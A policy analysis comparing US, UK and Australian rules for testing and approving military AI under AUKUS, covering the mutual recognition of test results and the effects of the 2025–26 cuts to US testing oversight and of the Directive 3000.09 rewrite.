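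American, Australian, British and New Zealand agencies wrote *AI Data Security* (May 2025) for defence contractors and operators of national security systems, among others. They advise organisations to record where data came from, use digital signatures to reveal later changes, and watch for drift, in which the data a system receives in use gradually stops resembling its training data. These are sensible precautions against an intruder who changes labels after the recordings are complete. They do much less about an analyst's honest mistake, because a digital signature on a wrong label shows only that the label hasn't changed since it was signed.

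Both documents give non-binding advice about security in general. Military users can apply them to the software in a weapon, but neither sets an acceptable error rate for identifying targets or requires a person to approve an attack.

The Technical Cooperation Program grew out of a 1957 agreement between the United States and Britain, and Canada, Australia and New Zealand joined later. Defence scientists from the five countries use it to exchange research and run joint experiments in fields that include sensors, conventional weapons and autonomous systems. In November 2018, before AUKUS, they met at Jervis Bay in Australia to control several countries' uncrewed vehicles through shared software. These scientists could agree on how to measure a sonar model's errors. They could also bring in testers from Canada and New Zealand, who have less at stake in an AUKUS delivery date. But the programme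 is for research and has no power to make a navy use a test or to keep a system out of service.

### Incident reports and common test sets

None of the public accounts of the P-8A software, the AI Toolbox or the RAAIT agreement describes a common test set or a duty to tell partners when a model fails. According to Pollard, the RAAIT agreement covers work to "evaluate and improve the resilience and dependability of autonomous systems". The partners could therefore arrange both measures under it, and may already have done so in secret. The nearest public equivalents are the operational lessons Britain receives from its partners' P-8As and the Royal Navy's plan for a shared simulation environment. In 2026 Mako was still urging Australia to promote incident reporting for autonomous maritime systems across the wider region.

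Incident reports would probably be the easier of the two to start. Suppose an Australian crew gets a confident submarine alert but finds a survey ship. An American crew using the same version of the software would want to know within days. If the Australians attach the recording and it is marked AUSTEO (Australian Eyes Only), the report cannot leave the country without permission, which may take months. The partners could avoid this delay by agreeing beforehand on a short form that can always be shared among all three. It would list the model version, buoy type, general sea conditions, what the software reported and what was actually there.

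## National testing rules and the acceptance of an ally's test results

An American test report alone does not clear British or Australian crews to use the shared submarine-detection software. Each country has its own rules for testing and approving military AI, and none of the three main public texts allows officials to substitute an AUKUS partner's approval for their own decision. The general requirements are similar, but the rules differ in who must approve a system and in how much they require of testers.

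### What the three texts cover

The U.S. Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023) sets the American rules on autonomy, though US leaders have since ordered officials to rewrite it. It covers weapons, but not unarmed vehicles, cyber capabilities or mines. Joint Service Publication (JSP) 936, the UK Ministry of Defence's *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024), applies to military AI in general, from target recognition to personnel software. The Australian Department of Defence's *Policy Settings for Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence in Defence* (2026) is just as broad but much shorter, with few technical requirements.

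The difference in scope affects equipment that AUKUS is developing. Australia lists sea mines among its new undersea payloads. US Directive 3000.09 does not cover sea mines, even those laid by an AI-steered vehicle, though other American rules apply. The British and Australian policies would cover the AI in that vehicle whatever it carried.

| | United States | United Kingdom | Australia |
|---|---|---|---|
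| Who approves | Three senior officials before development and three before fielding, with exemptions | Depends on the ethical risk rating, up to a top civil servant or ministers | An "Accountable Officer" at each stage, plus legal review of weapons |
| Tests | Realistic trials against an enemy who adapts | Trials across the intended conditions, at their limits and beyond them | "Robust Test and Evaluation", in proportion to risk |
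| Human control | "Appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" | "Meaningful human control", in a form that suits the context | A control model that the Accountable Officer considers appropriate |
| Retesting | After changes, with a new senior review if the system differs substantially | After updates, for both old and new behaviour | Ongoing assurance, with a new legal review after a material modification |
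| What the public can see | The directive, but not decisions on individual weapons | The main rules, ethics panel minutes and a progress report | The policy, but not the results of legal reviews |

### Who approves a weapon

The American directive is the only one of the three that names the officials who must approve an autonomous weapon. The Pentagon's under secretary for policy and the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve it both before development and before fielding. The under secretary for research must also approve development, and the under secretary for acquisition must also approve fielding. Among other things, these officials have to verify that the design accounts for risks to people and objects that are not targets.

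Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt from this senior review. So are three other kinds of weapon, as long as they target only equipment, such as incoming missiles: supervised systems that protect crewed ships or bases from sudden or massed attacks, supervised systems that defend uncrewed vehicles, and autonomous weapons that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force.

A UUV that patrolled a strait and chose which submarines to sink would need both approvals. Its commander could not avoid them by ordering it to attack any submarine of a certain class, because under the directive a type of target does not count as a specific group that an operator has selected.

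The Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive the senior review in urgent cases, but the waiver does not cover the directive's separate section on testing. The directive also defines fielding as operational use, "rather than testing, exercises, or experiments", so an AUKUS trial can happen before anyone has approved the weapon for service.

It is hard to tell how strict the senior review is in practice. Human Rights Watch (2023) reported that, as of 2019, no weapon was known to have gone through it, and that a Pentagon official declined to comment on individual systems in January 2023. Perhaps nobody had proposed a weapon of the kind it covers, or every proposal was exempt, or the reviews were secret.

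Britain bases the level of approval on a project's ethical risk. Low-risk projects are approved within the part of the ministry that runs them. The riskiest go to the Second Permanent Under-Secretary, one of the ministry's top civil servants, or, in exceptional cases, to ministers. AI that contributes to the use of physical force gets special attention. This approach can cover software that the American senior review does not. A program that recommends 200 targets a day could get a critical rating in Britain, but would not need the American review if an operator selected each target.

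Officials base the rating on the risk that remains if all the safeguards work as intended, so the rating can be too low. For example, a project's rating might drop from severe to moderate because the team plans for an operator to check every target. If the operator turns out to have only ten seconds per target, the safeguard may be worth little, but the project will already have gone to a lower level for approval.

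Australia requires an identifiable official to be accountable for an AI system at every stage of its life. That official must document and accept the system's risks and limitations, and tell the next official about them before handing over. The policy sets no minimum rank and creates no special panel for autonomous weapons. The Strategist's *The ADF is integrating AI faster than it can govern it* compares this unfavourably with the American review by senior officials. Article 36 is a duty to review new weapons, but the article describes it as a rule about targeting.

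That legal review is the firmest check in the Australian policy. Staff must seek legal advice as early as possible on whether and when a weapon that uses AI needs a review. Britain has the same treaty duty, while the United States requires legal reviews under its own policies. In the Parliament of Australia's *Artificial Intelligence and Autonomous Weapons related issues*, the defence department said it would not deploy a weapon that it could not use lawfully. But lawyers mainly assess whether forces can use a weapon lawfully, so a sonar model that misses half of all submarines could pass.

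### Tests before use and after each change

American testers must show that a weapon works in realistic conditions against an enemy who changes tactics, and they must look for unexpected behaviour. If the weapon cannot complete an attack within the time and area its commander intended, it must stop or ask an operator.

The directive also requires tests of whether engineers can quickly reprogram an AI system with new data. Before a system is fielded, the senior officials must verify that engineers can make such changes fast enough to correct unintended behaviour. The quick retraining that the AUKUS partners demonstrated at Upavon is therefore partly a safety requirement in American policy. This weakens the criticism that such speed is only a risk, provided that someone tests the corrected version.

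Under JSP 936, developers must define the conditions in which the AI should work, such as certain depths, temperatures and types of buoy. Testers must cover those conditions, including their limits and realistic unusual cases, and show that the system behaves safely outside them. They must also keep the data for training, testing and final verification separate. If a model moves to equipment with a different processor or different sensors, someone must analyse how the differences affect it. This would apply to a British drone model loaded onto an Australian aircraft.

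Neither text sets a pass mark. The American directive calls for "sufficient confidence", and the British one for confidence in proportion to the risk. Two navies could therefore both follow their rules while one accepts a false alarm rate of 5% and the other allows only 1%. Australia's policy calls for reliable performance "against well-defined use cases" but gives no method for testing it. The parliamentary committee wrote that the department would need to develop frameworks for verifying and validating these systems before they enter service. The department may have more detailed unpublished instructions.

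The rules on retesting matter most for models that engineers retrain often. In the earlier example, a drone model learns to recognise OT-90 armoured vehicles as well as Challenger 2 tanks. Under JSP 936, testers must check the new behaviour and confirm that the model still recognises the tanks. If the model guided an American weapon, testers would have to check that its critical safety features still worked. Officials would also have to decide whether the algorithm or the set of targets now differed so "substantially" that the weapon needed a new senior review. Australia reviews the legality of "materially modified" weapons, so its lawyers would have to decide whether adding a target type was a material change.

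International practice would offer little help. According to the Lieber Institute's *State Submissions on the Legal Review of AWS and Possible Good Practices* (2024), countries have no agreed format for legal reviews, and experts were still discussing which modifications should trigger another one. If engineers retrain a model every week, somebody has to decide each time whether it needs another review.

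Britain's rule is the strictest on paper because it explicitly requires tests of both old and new behaviour after an update. But the ministry calls JSP 936 an "aiming point or ideal end state", since many of the supporting tools are unfinished, and tells teams that cannot yet comply to understand the risk and plan how to comply. CSIS found in its analysis of British procurement that contracts did not yet set out concrete duties to monitor AI and to keep showing that it works after each modification. A supplier might therefore deliver a retrained model without having agreed to provide the evidence that British testers need.

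### Human judgment and human control

American policy does not require a person to approve each attack. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* pointed out before the 2023 revision that the policy did not contain the phrase "human in the loop." The 2023 text kept the same approach. A commander might exercise "appropriate" judgment by choosing the area, the time limit and the permitted targets before launching the weapon.

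Britain's phrase, "meaningful human control", sounds more demanding, but the decisions officials would make under the two phrases probably differ less than the wording does. The ministry accepts that the right kind of human involvement depends on the context, and expects that developers could modify most concepts until they comply. The British rules might well allow the week-long patrol in the strait if the vehicle were confined to a small enough area and had a short enough list of targets and a reliable way to stop.

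Australia lets the Accountable Officer choose a "control model", a description of how people and machines share the work. The policy gives examples ranging from direct human oversight to "Machine-Machine-Teaming" but does not tie any of them to particular weapons. The Australian Human Rights Commission told the parliamentary committee that it wanted an informed person in the loop and a ban on lethal technology that could not work with one. The committee concluded that existing international humanitarian law could regulate these weapons, and did not go as far as the Commission wanted.

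None of the three policies specifies how much time or information an operator must have. An article in The Cove, an Australian Army professional forum, discusses commanders who have less than 90 seconds to respond to an AI recommendation to strike. The article found no standard in published Australian doctrine for judging such a commander's decision. An officer could satisfy the written policy by putting a person in front of the screen, even if that person has no time to disagree.

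### What outsiders can check

Britain publishes the most about how it applies its rules. The UK Ministry of Defence's *MOD AI Ethics Advisory Panel minutes 24 May 2024* (2024) describe early attempts by the army and the agency responsible for submarines to put JSP 936 into practice, and include the reminder that "Responsible AI is not free". The ministry's *Laying the Groundwork Responsible AI Senior Officers Report 2025* (2025) covers the officers who oversee AI in each part of the organisation. According to the law firm Burges Salmon, the ministry's Defence AI Centre has also published a practitioner's handbook. However, the detailed second part of JSP 936 is not available to the general public, and the first part replaces references to many other rules with the words "extant internal policy".

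The Australian Human Rights Commission objected that governments do not have to disclose the results of Article 36 reviews, and that nothing compels a country to conduct one if it fails to. This secrecy affects parliaments and the public more than allied testers, who may see classified reports. It also prevents outsiders from comparing how strictly the three countries apply their rules.

### Why the rules are alike

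Most of the similarities between national testing rules began before AUKUS or came through other channels. The U.S. Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09* (2012) had separate sections on testing and senior review nine years before the pact. Experts told Breaking Defense (2023) that the directive's 2023 revision added a working group and a flowchart to make the process easier to follow, but imposed no major new limits.

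Australian diplomats called Article 36 reviews particularly important in *LAWS GGE 13-17 November 2017* (Australian Mission in Geneva, 2017), a statement to international talks on autonomous weapons. Two years later, according to Devitt and Copeland, Australia described a nine-stage system of control that starts with law and policy, continues through testing, certification and training, and ends with an evaluation after the weapon's use.

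The British and Australian ethical principles match most closely. Britain adopted human-centricity, responsibility, understanding, bias and harm mitigation, and reliability in 2022. The principles in Australia's 2026 policy are human-centric, accountable, explainable, "Bias and Harm mitigation", and "Reliable and Secure". The similarity is unlikely to be a complete coincidence, because the Australian defence department had told the parliamentary committee that British and American policies were among the sources informing its own.

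Officials can borrow from a public document without a defence pact. The Australian policy cites two Australian government frameworks as the source of its principles. It also states that it implements commitments from the REAIM summits and the Political Declaration. It does not mention AUKUS. JSP 936 describes Britain's principles as closely aligned with NATO's. Meetings between AUKUS officials may have encouraged some of this borrowing, but showing this would require evidence such as a draft or minutes.

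Older research partnerships are another possible route. Devitt and Copeland report that Australia was trying out its method for managing ethical risks in military AI through The Technical Cooperation Program, a five-country defence research group. The idea of working with allies on responsible AI predates AUKUS. *Key Considerations for the Responsible Development and Fielding of Artificial Intelligence* (Horvitz, Young and colleagues, 2021) identified areas where such work would help with interoperability and trust. Its recommendations were developed for a US commission on which Horvitz sat.

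Australia has also promoted common legal practice more widely. It hosted expert meetings in Sydney in 2023 and 2024, and the first produced a list of 30 possible good practices for reviewing autonomous weapons. Governments outside AUKUS can use the list too.

### What accepting an ally's results would involve

Mutual recognition can vary in how much of an ally's work it covers. Britain might take American measurements and judge for itself whether they are good enough. It might also accept the American conclusion that the software works in certain conditions. Accepting American approval for service would go furthest, but JSP 936 does not allow Britain to do that automatically.

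Before British forces use foreign AI, the Responsible AI Senior Officer in charge must be satisfied that it meets British policy, even if Britain will retrain the model itself. When Britain shares its own AI, JSP 936 only recommends that the officer make sure, as far as possible, that the partner's use would be in line with British policy.

The British officer needs evidence to make that decision. Whoever owns the risk of reusing a model must have access to relevant information about it. This should include its known errors and the conditions it was designed for. An American model that arrives without its training data or detailed test results may leave gaps in this evidence. The ministry warns that its teams may then have to set up extra assurance work.

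Secrecy makes it harder to accept an ally's test results. In Britain, JSP 936 partly settles how officials should mark a trained model by requiring it to have at least the same classification as the data used to develop it. One SECRET recording in the training data makes the whole model at least SECRET, so an allied tester without the right clearance could not examine it.

Allies could make acceptance easier by exchanging specific claims with the evidence for each. *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (2025) proposes this approach for American defence AI, with evidence ranging from the origin of training data to cybersecurity test reports. One claim might be that version 12 of a sonar model finds 90% of submarines in cold, deep water with American buoys. Australia could accept that claim and still run its own tests in warm, shallow water with Australian buoys.

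Allies who see the same evidence might still disagree about what it proves. *Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems* (2022), a study of civilian AI, found it difficult to set objective criteria that would lead different auditors to the same result. It also considered letting suppliers hide parts of the evidence to protect intellectual property, which conflicts with safety. Among allies, military secrecy would create the same conflict.

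### A worked example

Suppose, for illustration, that a new undersea payload has a dangerous software fault and each country's testers have a 20% chance of missing it. If all three teams test independently, the chance that they all miss it is 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.8%. If only the Americans test and the other two countries accept the result, the chance is 20%, 25 times as high. In return, Australia and Britain each save the cost of a test campaign.

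Real teams would probably not be fully independent, because they may share recordings, simulators and ideas about what to look for. Suppose one fault in ten never shows up in the shared data, so no team can find it. If each team still misses 20% of faults overall, it misses that tenth and one in nine of the rest. The chance that all three miss a fault is then 0.1 + 0.9 × (1/9)³, or about 10%.

In that case, the second and third teams help much less than they seem to. Two teams together would miss about 11% of faults, and adding the third would lower that only to about 10%. The allies would do better to spend the third team's budget on recordings from a different sea.

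More testing can also cause delays, in addition to costing more money. If each of three independent teams has a 5% chance of wrongly failing a sound system, the chance that at least one does so is about 14%. A rule that any ally's failed test stops the whole project would cause some needless delays.

The 0.8% figure also depends on the teams telling each other what they find. If the Australians discover the fault and stop using the payload without telling the others, British and American crews will still have the faulty payload. An agreement to report every failed test could therefore matter more for safety than an agreement to accept every pass.

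The allies could also combine recognition with short checks. Suppose Australia and Britain accept the American report, but each runs the software on recordings the developers have never heard. If each check independently catches half of the remaining faults, the chance of missing a fault falls from 20% to 5%. These checks would cost far less than two full test campaigns and would keep people in each country in practice. techUK's *The UK's defence AI sovereignty gap is assurance* (2026), a guest article for the British technology trade association, argues that sovereignty in AI depends on being able to verify independently what a system does. A country that accepted its ally's results for ten years without checks might no longer have anyone able to do that verification.

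### Airworthiness and NATO as models

Military aviation already uses recognition. An airworthiness authority decides whether a military aircraft's design is safe to fly. Before it relies on a foreign authority's certificates, it examines that authority's independence, staff and rules. If satisfied, it can accept much of the foreign work and concentrate on differences in how its own forces will use the aircraft, such as extra equipment or a hotter climate. For example, Australia and Britain did not have to certify the P-8A from scratch because the US Navy had already certified it.

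This practice has produced shared rules as well as accepted certificates. European defence authorities wrote common military airworthiness requirements, and Australia began basing its own regulations on them in 2016, five years before AUKUS. Evidently, countries can align their safety rules closely without being in the same alliance.

Test results for AI would be harder to accept in this way because AI can change so quickly. An aircraft's wing keeps its shape, but engineers may retrain its sonar software twice in a week. Negotiating the acceptance of each version would make little sense, so Britain could instead recognise an American test organisation and agree on which changes it must retest. Britain would then depend heavily on that organisation staying independent and keeping its standards.

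An ally's safety documents can miss serious dangers. In 2006 a British Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan and crashed, killing all 14 people aboard. An official review found that the aircraft's safety case, the documents meant to show that it was safe, had missed the danger. An ally that accepted the safety case without inspecting the aircraft would have missed it too. After the review, Britain created a more independent Military Aviation Authority.

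NATO's Data and Artificial Intelligence Review Board is closer to AUKUS's subject but has produced much less. In early 2023, NATO planned for the board to finish a certification standard for responsible AI by the end of that year. In November 2024, JSP 936 described both the standard and advice on managing risk as still in development. Britain expected the results to inform later versions of its own rules. Australia is not a member of NATO, so it would have to adopt any such standard separately. A certificate that developers followed responsible practices would also give a navy little information about how often a particular model misidentifies a ferry as a warship.

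### What AUKUS has so far

There is no clear public sign that the AUKUS partners have a common AI test standard or an agreement to accept one another's test results. They have promised shared standards for the signature project's equipment and a common baseline for autonomy, either of which could grow into a testing agreement. JSP 936 calls ethical and technical interoperability with partners "a live discussion", and its passage on foreign AI names NATO but not AUKUS.

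Less formal arrangements probably exist within projects. The team behind the P-8A software compared several versions during an American exercise, and someone must have judged one good enough to use on an Australian aircraft. The partners have not said who made that decision or whether Australia repeated any of the American tests.

The AUKUS partners will more often have to decide whether to accept each other's test results once the signature project starts delivering payloads in 2027, because they expect to use the payloads on each other's vehicles. If an American payload contains AI, a British officer will have to be satisfied that it meets JSP 936 before the Royal Navy uses it. The evidence that officer asks for, and whether the United States provides it, will be a better guide to how far the partners accept each other's testing than another joint statement about standards.

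## Whether changes in US testing rules carry over to Australia and Britain

The test evidence American officials can offer their partners depends on how the United States tests its own weapons. Since May 2025 the Trump administration has cut the Pentagon's independent testing office, told the armed forces to adopt AI faster and ordered a rewrite of Directive 3000.09. Britain and Australia have made no matching change to their main published rules. But both countries use American weapons, software and test results, so weaker American testing could put their forces at greater risk even if neither government changes its own policy.

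### The cuts to the testing office

On 27 May 2025 Pete Hegseth told DOT&E to stop any work that the law did not require or that duplicated someone else's, and to cut its civilian staff. The armed services run most of the operational tests of their own new weapons. DOT&E's staff review the plans and results and report to Congress, which created the office in 1983.

DOT&E had 126 civilian positions before the order, 106 of them filled, and was left with 30, according to *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns*, a Breaking Defense article summarising a June 2026 GAO report. Officials also removed 90 of the 173 programmes that were on the office's oversight list in May 2025. The Pentagon had cancelled or merged some of these, but officials decided that others no longer needed oversight.

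The shorter list did not make up for the lost staff. Before the cuts there were about 1.6 listed programmes for each civilian in post. Afterwards there were about 2.8, roughly 70% more, if nobody added programmes to the list. This is a crude measure, because not every civilian there assesses weapons and the office has military staff too. The officers who assess weapons told GAO that they had to cover more programmes, or programmes in areas they did not know well, and that gaps had appeared in electronic warfare expertise. They thought troops were now more likely to receive weapons with "undocumented operational shortfalls".

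These are informed people describing a risk, and some had just lost most of their colleagues. Breaking Defense gives no example of a faulty weapon that reached troops because of the cuts. A year is probably too short for many such cases to become known.

In the letter accompanying its findings in *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026), GAO asked whether Congress should explicitly require DOT&E to oversee programmes on the "middle tier" of acquisition, a streamlined route for developing and fielding equipment quickly. Autonomous systems are natural candidates for that route. GAO also asked whether the Pentagon needs its own repository for digital test data, which a contractor now manages, and whether DOT&E needs more secure workspace for overseeing classified programmes.

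Hegseth argued that DOT&E had "redundant, non-essential" functions that slowed the delivery of good weapons. He estimated that the changes would save $300 million a year. The services still test what they buy, and a second team reviewing the same results may add weeks and find little. But an army tester who reports a serious fault may delay a programme that the army's leaders want, and DOT&E's staff do not work for those leaders. Counting the faults that DOT&E found after service testers had missed them would show how much of its work was duplication.

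### Orders to adopt AI faster

On 9 January 2026 Hegseth issued an AI strategy for the whole department. Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026), in *The NDAA*, a commentary on defence legislation, quote its claim that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Alignment here means how closely a system's behaviour matches what people want from it. The commentary contrasts the strategy with a law passed weeks earlier, in which Congress told the Pentagon to weigh the drawbacks of slower AI development against the benefits of better security.

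Liang (2026) reports in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* that Hegseth also told the department to require AI suppliers to accept "any lawful use" of their models. Anthropic, an American AI company, refused contract changes that would have removed its safeguards against using its models for fully autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance. In February and March the Pentagon responded with what Liang calls "unprecedented coercive actions" against the company.

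The new contract terms about permitted uses remove one possible check, although they do not change how anyone tests a model. Without them, a company could refuse a use because it doubted that its model was reliable enough. Now the Pentagon alone makes that judgment, with fewer independent testers to help.

President Trump went further on 5 June 2026 in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). The memorandum replaced one from the Biden era on the same subject, blamed earlier administrations for "undue bureaucracy", and told the national security agencies to eliminate "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment". It gave Hegseth 90 days, until 3 September, to update Directive 3000.09 and requires him to review it every year after that.

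The memorandum also requires AI systems to be "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable", and Trump defined robustness to include performance outside the conditions a system was built for. The Pentagon, acting through the NSA, and the Director of National Intelligence had 120 days to submit standard methods for TEVV. The White House would therefore reject the charge that it has sacrificed testing for speed. Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) finds that the memorandum kept the earlier language on human accountability but dropped requirements for several layers of review before deployment. It also doubts that agencies can pursue speed and safety together as easily as the memorandum's wording suggests.

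### The rewrite of Directive 3000.09

By early December 2026, three months after the deadline, there was no clear public sign that the Pentagon had issued the new directive. No public text was available to compare with the 2023 version, which requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" and realistic tests.

Congress may know more than the public about changes to the directive, because three laws described by Basumallik and colleagues require the Pentagon to keep the defence committees informed. It must brief them within 30 days of any change to the directive, report every year until the end of 2029 on the lethal autonomous weapons it approves and deploys, and notify them in writing within 30 days of waiving the directive's requirements. A waiver notice must be unclassified and explain the reason, so an Australian official might eventually see one. But an ally that relies on the directive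 has no similar right to be told when it changes.

People who have guessed at the new version's contents disagree. Small Wars Journal expected looser rules for non-lethal or lower-risk systems, with a person still "in the loop" for lethal ones. A Pentagon official told NOTUS, in *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, that under the directive a human operator has always been in the loop when forces use autonomous capabilities. The 2023 text does not require that, so the new version would be stricter if it added the requirement.

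Michael Horowitz, who worked on the 2023 revision, told NOTUS that he was not especially worried about the update, because he trusted the armed forces to want reliable weapons. But he wanted Congress to require by law that humans make decisions about the use of force.

Some of the argument concerns definitions. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, favoured a more limited update. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* proposed treating the whole "kill chain", the series of steps from finding a target to attacking it, as a weapon system. That could extend the rules to software that only recommends targets, which they mostly don't cover now. Under a narrower definition, fewer weapons would need senior approval, even if the Pentagon left every test requirement in place.

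The annual review, which CSIS says is the directive's first fixed revision cycle, creates a practical problem for allies. A British officer who receives an American test report in 2029 may have to ask which version of the directive the testers followed and how it differs from the others.

### Senator Gallego's questions about allies

A week after Trump signed the memorandum, Ruben Gallego, a Democratic senator from Arizona, wrote to Hegseth about the danger to American troops and their allies. He asked six questions, including whether and how often the United States has briefed its allies on autonomous weapons that it fields in or moves through their territory (Gallego, 2026). Others concerned friendly fire and the protection of civilians in countries that host American forces.

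Gallego's most original worry was that an enemy might deliberately cause an accident. For example, an enemy might find a way to make an American autonomous vehicle operating from an Australian port misidentify a fishing boat as a threat. If the vehicle attacked the boat, Australians might demand that the Americans leave, and the enemy would have damaged the alliance without attacking either country. Testers might miss this weakness if they looked only for faults that could lose a battle.

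The letter also covered decision-support software. NOTUS reports that AI systems have helped American forces identify targets in the war with Iran, and that this use came under scrutiny after the United States mistakenly struck a girls' school labelled as a military facility. Outdated data reportedly caused the mistake. A stricter rule on autonomous weapons would probably not have prevented the strike, and neither would a test showing that a model read its data correctly.

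Gallego asked for answers by 26 June. He had received none when he spoke to NOTUS the week after sending the letter, though the deadline had not yet passed.

### Congress and the Autonomous Warfare Command

Congress's annual defence policy bill could limit how far the Pentagon loosens its rules. The Senate Armed Services Committee approved its version for fiscal 2027 on 10 June, by 18 votes to 9 (Breaking Defense, 2026). Liang describes the bill's unusually detailed rules for autonomous weapons. Operators would have to be able to supervise a system, stop it and take manual control, and the system would have to record the data and logic behind its choice of targets. The bill would also write the existing senior review into law and require the Pentagon to collect reports of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses in one place.

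DOT&E would have to ensure that these systems work in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts. But the Pentagon's budget request for the same year would cut DOT&E's funding by two-thirds, according to Liang. If Congress passed the rule and accepted the cut, about 30 civilians would have a new legal duty and much less money to carry it out.

The House bill is less demanding and would give the Pentagon a year after enactment to update its policy. According to Basumallik and colleagues, the updated policy would have to include procedures for identifying which commanders or operators authorise, supervise and end each use of force. The Senate text does not directly address the directive's waiver, so it is unclear whether the Deputy Secretary of Defense could still skip the senior review in an urgent case.

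The House passed its bill in July by 216 votes to 212, according to Williams's *House narrowly passes $1.15 trillion defense bill* (2026). The Senate bill stalled on 14 July, when a motion to begin considering it received 50 of the 60 votes it needed, with 46 against, according to LegiScan's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026). In mid-November the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Defense, 2027* still cited the bill by its Senate number, which suggests that it had not become law. Most of the provisions on testing and human control were therefore still proposals that negotiators could drop.

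The Senate bill would also create a command for robotic and autonomous systems. Hegseth announced his own version, the Autonomous Warfare Command, on 30 September 2026. Vincent (2026) reported in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* that a 30 November memo set a target of 1 October 2027 for the command to begin operating. The Pentagon wants to choose the command's first permanent commander by 7 January. Such a command needs approval from Congress, but the memo's two signatories wrote that if Congress did not pass a law, Hegseth could "delegate available authorities as necessary".

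The mission statement that Vincent quotes covers building cheap uncrewed systems quickly and in large numbers, but not testing them. The Senate committee listed interoperability among the duties of its proposed command, which could make the command a natural partner for British and Australian drone programmes. Allied officers might then deal mainly with an organisation whose success depends on how many systems it fields, in the same year that the first AUKUS undersea payloads are due.

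### What London and Canberra have done with their own rules

Britain's main rulebook for military AI, JSP 936, predates all of these changes. The Cove describes British forces as working under the version dated 13 November 2024, six months before Hegseth cut DOT&E. This suggests that Britain has kept its written standard. However, the second part of JSP 936 is unpublished, so outsiders could easily miss a change to it.

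British leaders have since put more emphasis on speed, as the Rapid AI Delivery Taskforce and its partnership with the Pentagon show. This emphasis might lead officials to spend less time on each test without changing the rules, but it is not evidence that they have done so. Britain also had its own reasons to hurry, including what its forces had learned from the war in Ukraine.

Australia published its policy on military AI in 2026, after the United States had moved away from formal review by cutting DOT&E. The policy still requires accountability, testing and legal advice. It also gives officials a lot of discretion, but nothing in it links that discretion to the American changes.

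The Cove calls Australia's position on autonomous weapons at the United Nations "AUKUS-aligned". Australia was not among the 42 states that called for "meaningful human control" in a joint statement in September 2025. This is weak evidence of recent American pressure, because Australia was already reluctant to accept new international rules on these weapons before Trump returned to office.

The published record does not show that Australia or Britain has loosened its rules because the United States did. It is also early, since the American changes are between a few months and a year and a half old. The most important change is a directive with no public text, and British and Australian officials may not have seen it, which would make it hard to copy.

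### How weaker American tests could reach allies anyway

An ally can keep its own testing rules and still end up with more faults if American testing weakens. Suppose American testers used to catch 80% of the dangerous faults in a payload's software and now catch 60%. British testers follow the same rules as before and catch half of those the Americans miss. The share of faults that reaches British crews then rises from 10% to 20%. To get back to 10%, the British would have to catch three-quarters of the remaining faults instead of half, which would probably take more people, time at sea and recordings.

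It is not known whether this has happened to any AUKUS system. The clearest way to find out is to compare the 90 programmes that left DOT&E's list with the equipment that Australia and Britain buy. Much of the American equipment they already use, including the P-8A aircraft and the Mk 48 torpedo, entered service long before the cuts. The risk is greater for new weapons and for software updates to old ones.

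The cuts may also affect the joint trials less than the staffing figures suggest. DOT&E was apparently absent from the 2024 drone trials at Project Convergence, more than a year before Hegseth's order, so it had no role there for the cuts to weaken. The cuts would matter more later, if an American service wanted to buy one of the systems and its allies waited for the results of the full tests.

A change in American testing practice could reach allies faster through shared code than through hardware, because engineers can send them a retrained model in an afternoon. For example, if American engineers do most of the checking of the P-8A software and begin to do less, Australian crews might notice only that updates arrive sooner.

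Buying from the same contractors also gives smaller customers a financial reason to follow the largest customer's testing rules. Suppose a company sells 100 undersea vehicles, 90 to the United States and 10 to Britain, and a demanding test of the software costs $4 million. If both navies require the test, it adds $40,000 to the price of each vehicle. If the Pentagon stops requiring it and Britain does not, it adds $400,000 to the price of each British vehicle. British officials would face this pressure even if their own policy stayed the same. They could pay, accept a cheaper test or argue that their own trials were enough, and JSP 936 leaves room for that argument because it sets no pass mark.

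The "any lawful use" terms might spread in a similar way, although a supplier could agree to them in an American contract and keep its restrictions in a British one. Allies could be affected more directly by another contract rule in NSPM-11, which tells agencies to ensure that no company can materially modify an AI system on which American forces depend without the government's knowledge and approval. For a shared system, this could stop a supplier from sending out an untested update. It could also delay repairs, because a British company that found a dangerous fault in its part of the software might have to wait for US government approval to fix the American copies.

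If DOT&E reviews fewer programmes, the US may have less independent test evidence to send to London. The British officer who checks foreign AI against JSP 936 would then have to make up for more missing evidence. If Britain applied its rules honestly, the standard would not fall, but meeting it would be slower and more expensive. It is unclear whether officials would accept that delay with a delivery date approaching.

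Allies could find such a gap hard to notice. DOT&E reports to Congress each year on the progress and problems of major weapons programmes, and a programme that leaves its oversight list will presumably drop out of that report. An Australian official who found no problems listed for a weapon might not be able to tell whether it had no known problems or DOT&E had not examined it.

Direct political pressure is the least documented of these routes. NSPM-11 contains no request for allies to change how they test. It mentions them only in a passage about foreign AI that threatens the United States, which directs the State Department to share intelligence findings with them as appropriate. Pressure could still come in private or through a shared deadline. To show that pressure had changed a rule, a researcher would need evidence such as a British minute recording an American request, followed by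 a decision to drop a test.

The same dependence could bring stricter American rules to allies. If Congress required every autonomous weapon to record why it chose a target, manufacturers would probably include that function in the versions they sell abroad. Australian investigators could then use the records after an accident, if the United States gave them access. The Pentagon's collection of reports on failures and near misses would also help allies, but only if someone passed on the reports about shared equipment.

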